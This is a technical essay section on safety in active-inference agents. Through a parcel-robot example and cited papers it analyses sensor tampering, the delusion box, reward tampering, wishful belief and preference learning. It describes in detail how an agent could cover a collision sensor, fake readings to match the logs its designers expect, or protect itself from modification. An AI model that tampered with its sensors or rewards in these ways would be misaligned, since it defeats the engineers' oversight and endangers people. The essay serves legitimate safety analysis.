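More recent work applies constraints to information as well as safety. Kouw's method requires that the agent expect to learn at least a set amount about the hidden state and its own model from its observations. The program solves for the weight on information gain that meets this requirement. If the agent would learn enough anyway, the weight is zero. A weight of 1 reproduces ordinary expected free energy. In the grid world, an agent with this constraint and the same preferences that had led the standard agent to guess visited the cue in every trial. It reached the right goal in 84 percent of them, though correcting the preferences had worked better.

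Safety engineers could use the same kind of calculation to limit collisions. The parcel robot's softmax gives the fast plan a probability of 0.492, so its average collision rate is about 1.04 percent. The program would need to add a further penalty of 3.9 nats per collision to lower the average to 1 percent, or 68 nats to lower it to 0.5 percent. Designers who set penalties by hand would be unlikely to guess that halving the limit requires an added penalty 17 times as large.

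The example also shows why the exact wording of a limit matters. A 1 percent limit on the average collision risk still lets the robot take the fast plan on 47 percent of its trips, each with a 2 percent chance of a collision. Applying the limit to every plan would rule the fast plan out. Kouw similarly adds up the information requirement over all the steps in a plan, so a surplus at one step can make up for a shortfall at another. This saves computation and is harmless when the agent is collecting information. Adding up collision risk the same way would allow a very dangerous step as long as the others were safe enough.

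Sometimes no plan can meet the requirement. The weight in Kouw's method would then grow without limit, so the program caps it at 1,000, and the agent chooses the most informative plan. With a limit on collisions, a very large weight would similarly lead the robot to choose the plan with the fewest collisions. This is more useful than setting the preferred probability of a collision to zero, which would leave the robot unable to rank its plans at all. Designers might still prefer the robot to stop and call for help.

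Kouw argues that constraints like these describe what designers want from the agent and "should not be viewed as a priori knowledge". Active inference usually treats a goal as another expectation. That is natural enough for a preferred temperature, because a healthy body does spend most of its time near 37°C. It is much less natural for a collision probability of 10⁻⁹⁵⁹, which would be an absurd belief about any real building. If a formulation merges preferences with the agent's model of the world, such a number could make the agent's forecasts too optimistic. With a limit or penalty kept outside the model, the robot can still predict that a collision is likely.

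### Judging other agents' plans

Designers can also give the preferences to a separate supervisor. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes "gatekeepers" that score an agent's plans against a preference distribution chosen by the people affected, and step in when the risk is too high. The agent can have its own goals and doesn't need to use active inference.

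A test of the idea used a simulated highway with 24 vehicles. Twelve provided aggressive background traffic, and the other twelve were test vehicles with two driving styles. "Hotshot" vehicles followed other cars closely and changed lanes aggressively, while "Defensive" vehicles kept more distance. All twelve test vehicles started as Hotshots. Gatekeepers supervised either four or all twelve of them, and could switch the vehicles they supervised between the two styles.

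Every five steps, a gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calculated an average risk. It then averaged this with the results of neighbouring gatekeepers, so a vehicle might slow down because of a danger to others. The gatekeeper switched its vehicle to the Defensive style if the risk rose above 2.2 and switched it back if the risk fell below 1.8. The gap between the thresholds prevented constant switching.

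Walters and colleagues ran each arrangement 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps each time, and compared the results with runs in which all the test vehicles kept one style throughout. They designed the conditions to make collisions fairly common.

| Vehicles supervised | Collisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | slightly but measurably fewer than with all Hotshots | improvement smaller than with 12 supervised |
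| 12 of 12 | similar to all Defensive in the first half, more in the second | lower than either fixed style, especially around step 25 |

When gatekeepers supervised all twelve vehicles, the vehicles drove nearly as fast as Hotshots in the first half of the runs while keeping almost as much distance as Defensive drivers. Usually between 10 and 40 percent of the test vehicles were in Defensive mode. Neither the gatekeepers nor the Defensive style eliminated collisions. Walters and colleagues write that people who want fewer collisions need only change the preference distribution or raise the collision penalty. Either change still requires them to decide how much weight to give collisions.

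The loss in these results is minus the sum of three rewards the researchers wrote by hand. The first was highest at a target speed, the second subtracted a fixed amount for a collision, and the third rewarded defensive driving, with deductions for being close to other vehicles and for approaching them quickly. The researchers chose the size of the collision penalty by judgement, then converted the total into a preference distribution with a softmax.

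The gatekeepers' score turned this distribution back into the loss. Walters and colleagues left out the entropy terms of free energy because they assumed the gatekeepers could observe everything they needed and the preferences were accurate. They acknowledge that, without those terms, their risk measure equals expected utility with less weight on later steps. The experiment therefore shows that a supervisor with a good simulator can improve driving by switching between two styles. A supervisor using the three rewards directly would have made the same decisions.

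The loss result is also less independent than the collision result, because the gatekeepers chose driving styles by predicted loss and the researchers measured success by the same loss. If the defensive-driving reward had left out some danger, it would not have shown up in either the gatekeepers' predictions or the loss figures. The collision counts are a separate check, and by that measure full supervision did no better than making every vehicle drive defensively.

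Walters and colleagues also suggest that hiding the stakeholders' true preferences from an agent could help prevent reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. This is plausible because an agent can't directly maximise a score it has no access to, but the experiment did not test it. The test vehicles followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so they could not have hacked a reward whether or not it was hidden. A learning agent might infer some of the hidden preferences from when the gatekeeper intervened. Testing the claim would require vehicles that learn from experience and a gatekeeper with a flaw for them to find.

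## Preferring sensor readings or states of the world

An active inference agent has its own preferences and needs no reward from outside. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a practical difference from reinforcement learning, where each environment has to provide a reward signal. An active inference agent would pursue the same preferences in any environment. The lack of an outside reward signal doesn't show that such an agent can't hack its reward.

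The conclusion is wrong if the preferences are about observations. The agent then scores each plan by the sensor readings it expects, so it can get its preferred readings by altering a sensor and leaving the rest of the world as it was. This is called sensor tampering. With a separate reward channel, the agent would have reason to corrupt only that channel, but here it has reason to corrupt every sensor its preferences mention.

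### Covering the collision sensor

Until now the parcel robot has observed every outcome without error. Suppose instead that it detects collisions with a pressure sensor on its bumper, and that it can tape a pad of foam over the sensor before it leaves. With the foam on, a trip that ends in a collision gives the same readings as an on-time delivery. If the robot then takes the fast plan, it still collides on 2 percent of its trips, but it expects readings of 0.97 for "delivered", 0.03 for "late" and 0 for "collision". Their risk is

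0.97 × ln(0.97/0.90) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.099) ≈ 0.037 nats

| Plan | Actual collision rate | Readings (delivered, late, collision) | Risk of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2% | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.075 |
| Cautious | 0.1% | 0.80, 0.199, 0.001 | 0.045 |
| Fast, sensor covered | 2% | 0.97, 0.03, 0 | 0.037 |
| Cautious, sensor covered | 0.1% | 0.801, 0.199, 0 | 0.046 |

The robot ranks the fast plan with the sensor covered above both plans that leave it uncovered. Adding foam to the cautious plan makes its score slightly worse, because the target includes one collision reading per thousand trips. The robot covers the sensor only because the foam hides the collisions caused by moving fast.

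Strengthening the safety constraint makes tampering more attractive. If the designers cut the preferred probability of a collision to one in a million, the risk of the cautious plan with the sensor uncovered rises to 0.051 nats, while the risk of the fast plan with the sensor covered falls very slightly, to 0.036. A limit on the probability of a collision fails in the same way if it applies to readings, because covering the sensor guarantees that the readings stay within the limit.

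The robot can plan to cover its sensor with foam only if its model's hidden state records whether something covers the sensor and its observation model predicts the readings in that case. A robot with a cruder model can't make this plan, but it loses that protection as its model improves. A robot that learns its observation model from experience could discover the effect of foam by accident.

The ambiguity term does not rule the plan out, because it penalises only unpredictable readings. After a collision, a covered sensor always reads "delivered", so its ambiguity is zero, the same as a perfect sensor's.

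A working sensor would usually score worse on ambiguity than one covered with foam, even though the covered sensor misses every collision. Suppose the uncovered bumper gives a false alarm on 1 percent of on-time deliveries. The reading on such trips then has an entropy of 0.056 nats, and because 80 percent of trips under the cautious plan are on time, the plan's ambiguity is 0.045 nats. Foam brings this to zero because it stops the false alarms along with the true ones.

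The information-gain form of the score gives the same answer. Foam hides the difference between a collision and a delivery, so the fast plan's information gain drops from 0.232 to 0.135 nats. But the expected log preference improves by 0.136 nats, more than the 0.097 nats of information gain lost.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a much more general version of the problem. They imagine a device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box that can turn any observation into any other. They ask which agents would use the box. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner and planner that no computer could run.

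The closest of these to an active inference agent is a goal-seeker whose goal depends only on its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the goal would take five actions to reach without the box, but three fake observations from the box would satisfy it. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent uses the box at the latest once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2³⁻⁵, or 25 percent. For a reward maximiser that earns an average of 0.8 out of 1 without the box, the threshold is at most 1/(2 − 0.8), or about 83 percent.

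A third agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" and don't claim to have proved them all rigorously. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. The results therefore cover what an ideal planner would choose, but not how often a real robot would find such an opportunity.

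They note that the reward maximiser replaces only its reward and still receives accurate information about everything else, while the goal-seeker has to replace the observations themselves and so blinds itself. This counts against active inference in particular, because an active inference agent with preferences about camera images would also have to fake the images it needs for navigation.

An agent that has deceived itself may also remain active. When Ring and Orseau let the environment modify the agent's code, a goal-seeker has a reason to protect itself before it uses the delusion box. They suggest it might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate.

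*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents tampering as a function from the true reward to the reward the agent sees. Altering a sensor to always report 1 corresponds to a constant function, and an engineer could easily spot it. Foam on the bumper is harder to spot because it changes only the "collision" reading and leaves "delivered" and "late" unchanged.

A matching agent with full control over its readings would be even harder to catch, because its log would look exactly as its designers had specified, whatever the robot was doing in the corridors. A maximiser would fake an unbroken run of on-time deliveries, while an agent that matches p* would fake late parcels on 9.9 percent of trips and collisions on 0.1 percent, because that mixture has zero risk.

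### Changing the goal and changing its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, for example by editing the program that calculates it, or with the information the function receives about the world. The delusion box is an example of the second. Both differ from exploiting a badly chosen reward. For example, OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins from a reward for playfulness, but they didn't interfere with how that reward was calculated.

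In the parcel robot, p* replaces the reward function and takes its input from the bumper sensor. Active inference moves this function inside the agent but does not secure its input.

A preference distribution inside the agent is data on a computer, and a capable robot might edit it. If the robot replaced p* with the fast plan's forecast, the fast plan would have zero risk under the new target. Whether the robot would make this edit depends on which target it uses to evaluate the change. Under its current p*, the edit leads to fast driving with a risk of 0.075 nats, so the robot gains nothing. Everitt and colleagues call the principle of evaluating changes by the current target current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

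Hibbard (2011) proves in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent will keep its present goal if it uses that goal to evaluate changes to itself. His proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The result applies to bad goals too, so an agent that prefers certain sensor readings will keep preferring them.

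Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions to events and events to rewards. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its reward. If no path of arrows runs from a decision through the event to a reward, the agent has no such goal, however capable it is. The diagrams can rule incentives out but can't confirm them, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

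When the agent's preferences are over observations, its decision to apply the foam changes the reading, and the reading changes the score. Everitt and colleagues describe a safer arrangement, in which a signal affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to influence the signal is then to make it more informative. To get that arrangement in the parcel robot, the designers have to score what the reading is supposed to measure instead of the reading itself.

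### Preferences over hidden states

They can do this by defining p* over hidden states. Murray-Smith and colleagues define preferences this way from the start, and use observations only to correct the agent's beliefs about the environment. The parcel robot would then prefer trips that really end in a delivery, and would score each plan by the state of the world it expects the plan to produce.

The forecast of true outcomes for the covered fast plan is 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the same as for the ordinary fast plan. Its risk is therefore 0.075 nats, so the robot chooses the cautious plan, which has a lower risk of 0.045 nats. The robot predicts that the foam would change the readings, but the readings no longer affect the risk.

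Hibbard proposed this repair in response to Ring and Orseau. His agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility, the quantity it maximises, from variables in the model. In one of his two examples, the agent directly observes a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent scores a point when it correctly predicts the next value. It can also overwrite what it observes.

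An agent that leaves its observations alone is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. An agent that constantly overwrites them has to guess on every step, so it averages 0.5. The agent therefore has a practical reason to keep its observations accurate.

Hibbard argues from examples, as he acknowledges, and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents would avoid self-delusion. His argument also depends on the agent needing new observations. In a deterministic world, once the agent had learned an accurate model, it would gain nothing by observing the world further.

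The parcel robot can be in a similar position even though its world is unpredictable. If the bumper sensor only records how each trip ended, its reading doesn't affect any later action. Each plan then has the same risk whether or not foam covers the sensor, so the robot has no reason to apply the foam or to leave it off. Its engineers do have a reason to leave it off, because they need the collision record.

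The ambiguity term can break the tie in favour of covering the sensor with foam. With the false alarms described above, driving cautiously with the sensor uncovered scores about 0.09 nats, 0.045 for risk and 0.045 for ambiguity. Driving cautiously with the sensor covered scores 0.045. The robot drives as its designers want, but it disables the sensor because the sensor is noisy. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the ambiguity term has added a path from the sensor to the score. Designers could leave that term out for this sensor, or include a working sensor among the preferred states, but they would first have to foresee the problem.

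### Finding "collision" in a learned model

In the examples so far, the model has a state called "collision" that means what the designers mean by it. Engineers can arrange this when they write the model by hand. But a robot that learns its model from camera images and wheel counts gets unlabeled internal variables that help predict those observations.

Mazzaglia and colleagues write that an agent's internal states need not have the same structure as the states of the environment, and that nothing can ensure they do when the agent can't observe the environment directly. They also describe a problem with a common training method, which compares predicted and actual images pixel by pixel. A model can do well on this measure while leaving out small but important features and using much of its capacity to represent the texture of a wall. A person's foot at the edge of a doorway may occupy so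 few pixels that the model never represents it, and the designers then have no variable to attach the preference to.

Even if the model has a suitable variable, designers may pick the wrong one. Suppose they label past trips using the bumper sensor and search for the variable that best predicts the label. While the sensor works well, "the robot hit something" and "the bumper sensor fired" are true on almost the same trips, so the designers have little reason to choose one over the other based on the data. If they pick "the bumper sensor fired", they have written a preference over states that behaves like a preference over readings, and the robot will apply the foam after all.

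Mazzaglia and colleagues mention that designers can collect observations they like, such as photographs of a completed task, and let the agent infer the preferred states from them. This shortcut has the same problem, because the inferred states will distinguish a real delivery from a good fake only if the agent's model already does.

Hibbard's examples suggest how an agent could learn the difference between its observations and the state of the world. During training, his agent overwrites an observation for a step or two. When it stops, the original value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it, and the agent adds a separate variable for the state of the world. The parcel robot might cover its bumper during training, hit a padded wall and later find a dent. To explain the dent, its model would need to represent a collision that the sensor did not detect.

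Designers then have to identify the new variable for the agent. Hibbard does this with a description written in advance, such as "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent matches to its model once it has learned one. The match is easy in a world with three true-or-false variables. He suggests that a more advanced agent could have a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, with text, images and recordings to help it recognise John Smith and his health. He assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but doesn't describe them. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a later model does contain a match.

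The match also has to survive further learning, which Hibbard notes may attach a description to different parts of the model. Suppose the foam ends up over the bumper by accident and the model has no variable for it. The robot starts with experience equivalent to 100 fast trips, two of which ended in collisions, and updates its estimate of the collision rate by counting. Its engineers then test it on 1,000 fast trips and it records no collisions, so its estimate drops from 2 percent to 0.18 percent.

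If the missing probability goes to "delivered", the fast plan's risk falls to 0.036 nats, and the robot switches to that plan. The robot has not tampered with anything, and its preferences are still about states. But the variable "collision" now means a collision that the sensor detects, and the result is almost the same as if the robot had covered the sensor on purpose.

Designers can pin down more of what a model's internal states mean by specifying more of the model themselves. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that when people know the dynamics of the environment, such as its physics, they can build them into the model and force its internal states to share that structure. This makes it easier to find the states that represent "collision", and their meaning is less likely to shift. But designers must know the relevant part of the world beforehand, and if they are wrong about it, the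 built-in structure limits what the robot can learn about that part.

Murray-Smith and colleagues write that a useful model can be a very impoverished copy of the environment. Such a model may be enough for acting well in general, but an agent with preferences over states needs a model that is accurate about whatever those preferences concern. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that inaccurate models cause serious failures much simpler than self-deception, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair point about gross errors, which tend to show up quickly, but a model that misses collisions only when the sensor does could pass every test that relies on the sensor.

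### Believing that the goal has been met

An agent can tamper with its sensors without holding any false beliefs. The robot with preferences over readings knows it will collide on 2 percent of its trips. An agent can also satisfy its preferences by coming to believe, falsely, that the world is as it wants. Active inference is vulnerable to this because it represents goals and beliefs in the same form, as probability distributions, and some versions put both in one model.

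Suppose the robot detects a jolt. Based on its other evidence, it should assign equal probability to having hit someone on the way and to having rolled over a door sill and delivered on time. If it also uses p* as its prior for what happened, it weights the first possibility by 0.001 and the second by 0.90. The probability of a collision falls from one half to about one in 900, and the robot carries on. The more strongly its designers want to avoid collisions, the more evidence it needs before it will believe that one has occurred.

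The same error affects planning. If the robot multiplies the fast plan's forecast by p* and rescales the result, the predicted chance of a collision falls from 2 percent to about one in 43,000.

The standard reply is to use separate models for perception and planning. In the arrangement Mazzaglia and colleagues describe, the agent fits its model to what it has observed and uses its preferences only to evaluate the future. The parcel robot works this way, so after a jolt it would still assign a collision a probability of about one half.

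The reply works, but it loses part of what makes the theory distinctive. Millidge and colleagues say that biased perception is crucial to adaptive action in active inference, so an engineer who separates goals from the world model has moved towards control as inference. Separation also doesn't prevent sensor tampering, because the robot with the foam already had accurate beliefs. Mazzaglia and colleagues compare the agent to a "crooked scientist" who looks for evidence to support a biased hypothesis, and such a scientist can interfere with the instruments while knowing what they ought to show.

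In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Filan asks what makes an agent change the world instead of its beliefs. Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, explains that some of an organism's expectations are fixed. For example, evolution has set the body temperature an animal expects. Cold weather doesn't change that expectation, so the prediction error persists until the animal acts to warm itself.

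According to Kulveit, perceiving and acting differ mostly at the edge of the body. If a muscle contracted to 0.6 receives a prediction of 0.75, it can contract further to match the prediction, whereas a photoreceptor can only signal the error.

Filan objects that this leaves another way to remove the error. Someone who predicts they will be holding a cup could pick it up or look at a picture of their own hand holding it. Kulveit answers that such pictures are rare and that a still image wouldn't fit the person's model of the world. But he also cites the rubber hand experiments, in which an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time. People begin to treat the rubber hand as their own and react when someone threatens it with a knife. He says people might fall into such traps more often if convincing illusions were easier to make.

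This answer is more reassuring for animals than for machines. A robot with access to its own camera feed could replace the image with a stored one. Checking sensors against one another helps, because a fake then has to agree with all of them, but a robot that controls several sensors can fake them together. Fixing the preference stops p* from drifting towards whatever usually happens, but it doesn't prevent faking, because the robot can still be wrong about whether the world matches p*.

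Kulveit expects any mind built this way to do some wishful thinking by default. For example, someone who hopes to meet a friend may be quicker to mistake a stranger for that friend. Kulveit thinks difficulty in telling wishes from expectations could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued. If he is right, people manage well enough with a system that mixes the two, but their mistakes are a reason for engineers to keep wishes and expectations separate.

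A model can make wishful predictions even if it contains no preferences. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. When the model has to choose without that information, it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picks, although the right probability is still one half.

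The parcel robot could make this mistake if it learned from human couriers who could tell whether a floor was wet and hurried only when it was dry. Based on its camera, the robot estimates a 43 percent chance that the floor is wet. But when it considers the fast plan, it treats the plan as evidence that the floor is dry and lowers its forecast chance of a collision from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The fast plan's risk falls to 0.040 nats, so the robot prefers it to the cautious plan. The robot is too optimistic even though its designers kept p* out of the forecast, as the standard reply recommends.

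To avoid this, the robot has to treat its action as something it chooses, not as evidence about the floor, so that the chance of a wet floor stays at 43 percent whichever plan it considers. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls the mistake auto-suggestive delusion and finds that, in the case it analyses, retraining the model on the correct distribution removes it. The original data remain useful because the model can learn the structure of the task from them with little effort. For the parcel robot, retraining would mean learning from its own fast trips on wet floors, including the collisions, which requires a working collision sensor.

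## Where the preferences come from

The parcel robot's designers chose the numbers 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 themselves. A robot with more than three outcomes needs more numbers. Designers can write them by hand, copy them from an existing reward, let the agent build them up from experience or estimate them from what people do. Torresan and colleagues write that this choice has received "hardly any attention" in the literature, although active inference agents can't in general work out for themselves what they ought to do.

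### Writing preferences by hand

To find out how much the choice matters, Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn where each move led. Each episode lasted five steps, enough for four moves. With four options for each move, an agent had 4⁴ = 256 plans to compare. Only six reach the goal, because a successful plan needs two moves down and two to the right, in any order.

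The researchers varied how spread out the goal was and whether it changed from step to step. A sharp goal puts almost all the preferred probability on one square, while a spread-out goal gives some to every square and more to the nearer ones. The agent either uses the same distribution at every step or follows a series of intermediate goals, with a different distribution for each step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

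| Preference distribution | Result |
|---|---|
| Sharp, with intermediate goals | all ten agents succeed in every episode from the eighth on |
| Spread out, with intermediate goals | slower to learn, with some failures even after the 17th episode |
| Sharp, final goal only | on the goal square 14.2 percent of the time |
| Spread out, final goal only | on the goal square 15 percent of the time |

An agent can't reach the goal before the fifth step, so if the last two percentages count every step, their maximum is 20 percent and the agents succeeded in about 71 and 75 percent of episodes. Both groups did much worse for a while around episode 50. With ten agents in each group, the small difference between them is weak evidence that spreading the goal out helps.

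Agents with sharp intermediate goals learned less about the grid. They settled on one of the six routes, while agents with only a final goal eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the second group might cope better if something blocked a route, though they didn't test this.

Intermediate goals also require designers to know a good route beforehand. For the parcel robot, they would amount to a timetable, with the lift at step three and the second floor at step five. If the robot waited for someone to pass, it would fall behind and be penalised for missing later targets, even if it could still deliver on time. The targets along the CoastRunners course were also a kind of intermediate goal. A boat with a preferred position for each moment would have gained nothing by circling in the lagoon, but OpenAI would have had to work out where a good boat should be throughout the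 race.

Without intermediate goals, the agents often scored failing plans above successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term, which can be low for a plan because the agent has rarely tried it. Suppose a sharp goal assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the other eight. An agent that is certain a move will take it to a wrong square has a risk of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, for that step. If it instead thinks the move is equally likely to lead to any of the nine squares, its risk is only 1.9 nats.

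A successful route that the agent knows well leaves it on a wrong square after each of the first three moves, so the route's total risk is 13.9 nats. A plan whose results are completely unknown has a total risk of 7.6 nats, so the agent prefers it. If intermediate goals follow the successful route, that route matches its target at every step and its total risk is only 0.3 nats.

Torresan and colleagues recommend spread-out goals as a way to limit this mistake. In the example, spreading the goal out isn't enough, since a completely flat target increases the unknown plan's lead from 6.3 to 8.8 nats. The lead shrinks to 2.8 nats if the preferred probability falls by a factor of 20 with each square of distance from the goal, because each move towards the goal then improves the score. The researchers based the experiment's spread-out goals on distance, so the preferred probability fell with distance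 there too.

The agents usually reached the goal anyway, because they chose each move by its total probability across all the plans. If they had followed the single most probable plan, they would have failed more often.

A designer can write down a probability for each of nine squares, but not for every possible image, since a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that preferences over observations seem convenient, because a snapshot of the finished task is enough to state them. But active inference systems have rarely used them, because they are hard to match when the observations have many dimensions.

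A designer could instead photograph a delivered parcel and centre a bell curve on the brightness of each pixel. Suppose the photograph has 4,096 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the hallway lights are dimmer than in the photograph, lowering every pixel's brightness by 0.05, the surprise rises by 512 nats. If the lighting matches but the parcel is missing, changing 36 pixels by 0.4 each, the surprise rises by 288 nats. The robot would therefore prefer an empty doorstep in the right light to a parcel in dimmer light. Stating the goal in the model's internal variables avoids comparing pixels, but the designer then has to find the variable that represents delivery.

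### Copying preferences from a reward

Researchers who test agents on images often use environments that already supply a reward. Torresan and colleagues report that large active inference systems commonly include this reward among the agent's observations and mark high values as preferred. The highway gatekeepers got their preferences in a similar way, from a loss the researchers wrote by hand. Mazzaglia and colleagues say that treating rewards as observations avoids the problem of defining preferences, but that rewards are not naturally available either, and that the method works well only in well-engineered environments.

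Copying a reward into the agent's preferences brings back the original specification problem, as it would have with the CoastRunners score. It also turns the reward into a sensor reading, which gives the agent a reason to tamper with that reading.

Sajid and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent when given equivalent goals. Their version of FrozenLake has nine squares. One of two squares holds a Frisbee and the other a hole, and the agent does not know at first which is which. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or after 15 moves, and it scores 100 if the agent gets the Frisbee. They gave rewards to a reinforcement learning agent that plans with a learned probabilistic model, then converted the same rewards into preferences for an active inference agent.

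| What the researchers specified | Reinforcement learning: score (moves) | Active inference: score (moves) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 39.9 (9.2) | 44.0 (8.7) |
| the hole is bad | 0 (15) | 0 (15) |
| the Frisbee is good | 99.7 (3.0) | 99.5 (3.1) |
| the Frisbee is good and the hole is bad | 99.8 (3.0) | 99.5 (3.0) |

The second row is a small case of misspecification. The researchers penalised the hole but gave the Frisbee no value. This omission carried over from the reward to the preferences, so both agents avoided both squares until time ran out. Sajid and colleagues describe the two agents as implicitly equivalent when preferences are treated as a reward function. They also caution that FrozenLake doesn't represent all environments, and other tasks might reveal differences.

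Torresan and colleagues write that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They compare a sharp goal to a sparse reward, which an agent receives only at the end, and a spread-out goal to a dense reward, which it receives along the way. Intermediate goals correspond to reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress. If they are right, designers of preference distributions can draw on decades of experience with rewards, including how they fail.

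### Learning preferences from experience

An agent can learn its own preferences, so nobody has to write a preferred distribution by hand or define a reward. Sajid and colleagues represent the learned preferences with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to probability distributions. The agent keeps a count for each outcome, starting at 1 and adding 1 each time it observes that outcome. The preferred probability of an outcome is its count divided by the sum of all the counts.

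Suppose the parcel robot starts with counts of 1, 1 and 1 and makes 100 trips at full speed. It delivers on time on 95 trips, is late on three and collides on two. The counts are now 96, 4 and 3, so p* is 0.932 for "delivered", 0.039 for "late" and 0.029 for "collision". Under these preferences, the fast plan has a risk of 0.003 nats and the cautious plan 0.200, so the robot prefers to keep driving fast. If an identical robot made its first 100 trips at walking pace, with 80 on time, 20 late and no collisions, it would prefer the cautious plan, which would have a risk of 0.007 nats, compared with 0.137 for the fast plan.

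Designers can reduce this dependence on early experience by starting with larger counts. Counts of 900, 99 and 1 give the preferences they originally wrote, with the weight of 1,000 trips. But after another 100 fast trips with the same results as before, the counts are 995, 102 and 3. The preferred probability of a collision has risen from 0.001 to 0.0027, while the preference for punctuality has hardly changed. An outcome that designers want to be very rare starts with a very small count, so a few occurrences can greatly increase its preferred probability.

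The FrozenLake experiments produced similar results. In one version, Sajid and colleagues let the agent learn its preferences but not how the squares produce its observations. The agent came to prefer whatever it kept reaching, which was the hole in some runs and the Frisbee in others. Because the agent kept separate counts for each step, it also learned when to expect the hole, and it strongly preferred to be there at the fourth step. In another version, the agent learned both its preferences and how the squares produce its observations. It explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

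Sajid and colleagues interpret this as an agent observing its own behaviour and concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They acknowledge that when a problem's reward is specified beforehand, it is "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives". But under active inference, they consider such an agent successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and maintains it over time.

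An engineer could not use preferences learned this way as a standard of success. Sajid and colleagues justify them by arguing that any outcome an agent can achieve supports its viability in that environment. This is somewhat convincing for animals, because those that learned to prefer fatal outcomes left fewer descendants. But the FrozenLake agent started a new episode after every fall, so it could learn to prefer falling.

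Learning preferences from experience removes the need to specify a reward, as the 2019 paper says, but it does so by leaving out what the designers want. This is harmless if they have no preference. In most real tasks, though, their preferences are only vague, and the agent's history determines whatever they left unspecified.

Sajid and co-workers later developed Pepper, a method that adds this kind of learning to a planner based on expected free energy and uses no reward. They tested it in FrozenLake and in a small three-dimensional world. In a static environment, agents acquired sharp preferences and acted to satisfy them. When the environment kept changing, their preferences stayed uncertain and they kept exploring. This behaviour is useful for an agent that has to adapt, but designers still cannot control which preferences the agent will acquire.

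*Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention* presents a method called Nore and compares it with Pepper. Nore combines the agent's real experiences with ones it simulates using its world model, and an attention mechanism selects which memories should update the agent's preferences. A method like this might keep one bad week from setting the parcel robot's preferences, but the designers would have to give the mechanism a basis for ignoring the collisions and keeping the deliveries.

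### Learning preferences from people

People who do a task well show what they are aiming for, even if they can't write it down. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) therefore learns the agent's preferences from expert demonstrations instead of having someone specify them by hand. In the paper's mountain car example, a hand-written preference shaped like a bell curve around the goal position penalises the car for backing away from the goal, which it must do to gain enough speed to climb the hill.

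Shin and colleagues train a neural network on pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs. The network learns the probability of each next observation given the current one, and the agent uses this distribution as p*. The agent therefore prefers whatever an expert in its position would probably observe next. This provides intermediate goals without having to schedule them, because the target depends on the agent's current observation rather than the time step.

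At each step, the agent earns a reward equal to ln p* for the next observation plus a term for information. Shin and colleagues show that the expected free energy of the best rule for choosing actions obeys an equation very similar to Bellman's, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can use these rewards. The paper's subtitle, *Designing a Reward with Active Inference*, is accurate, because the agent still maximises a reward function, which the program estimated from demonstrations.

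Shin and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of observations for each task and averaged their results over 50 runs. In the mountain-car task, agents whose preferences were a hand-written bell curve learned very little, while those with learned preferences succeeded. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the hand-written version worked but was slower. In Acrobot, where a jointed pendulum has to swing its tip above a line, they didn't test a hand-written preference because it was unclear what it should be.

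Shin and colleagues' method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour and then maximises it. Their method did better than a well-known version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, on both tasks where they could compare the two. Behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's actions, did about as well as their method on the mountain car and better on CartPole. But cloning needs a record of those actions, while the preferences can be learned from observations alone. They acknowledge that their test environments were simple and that learning was unstable.

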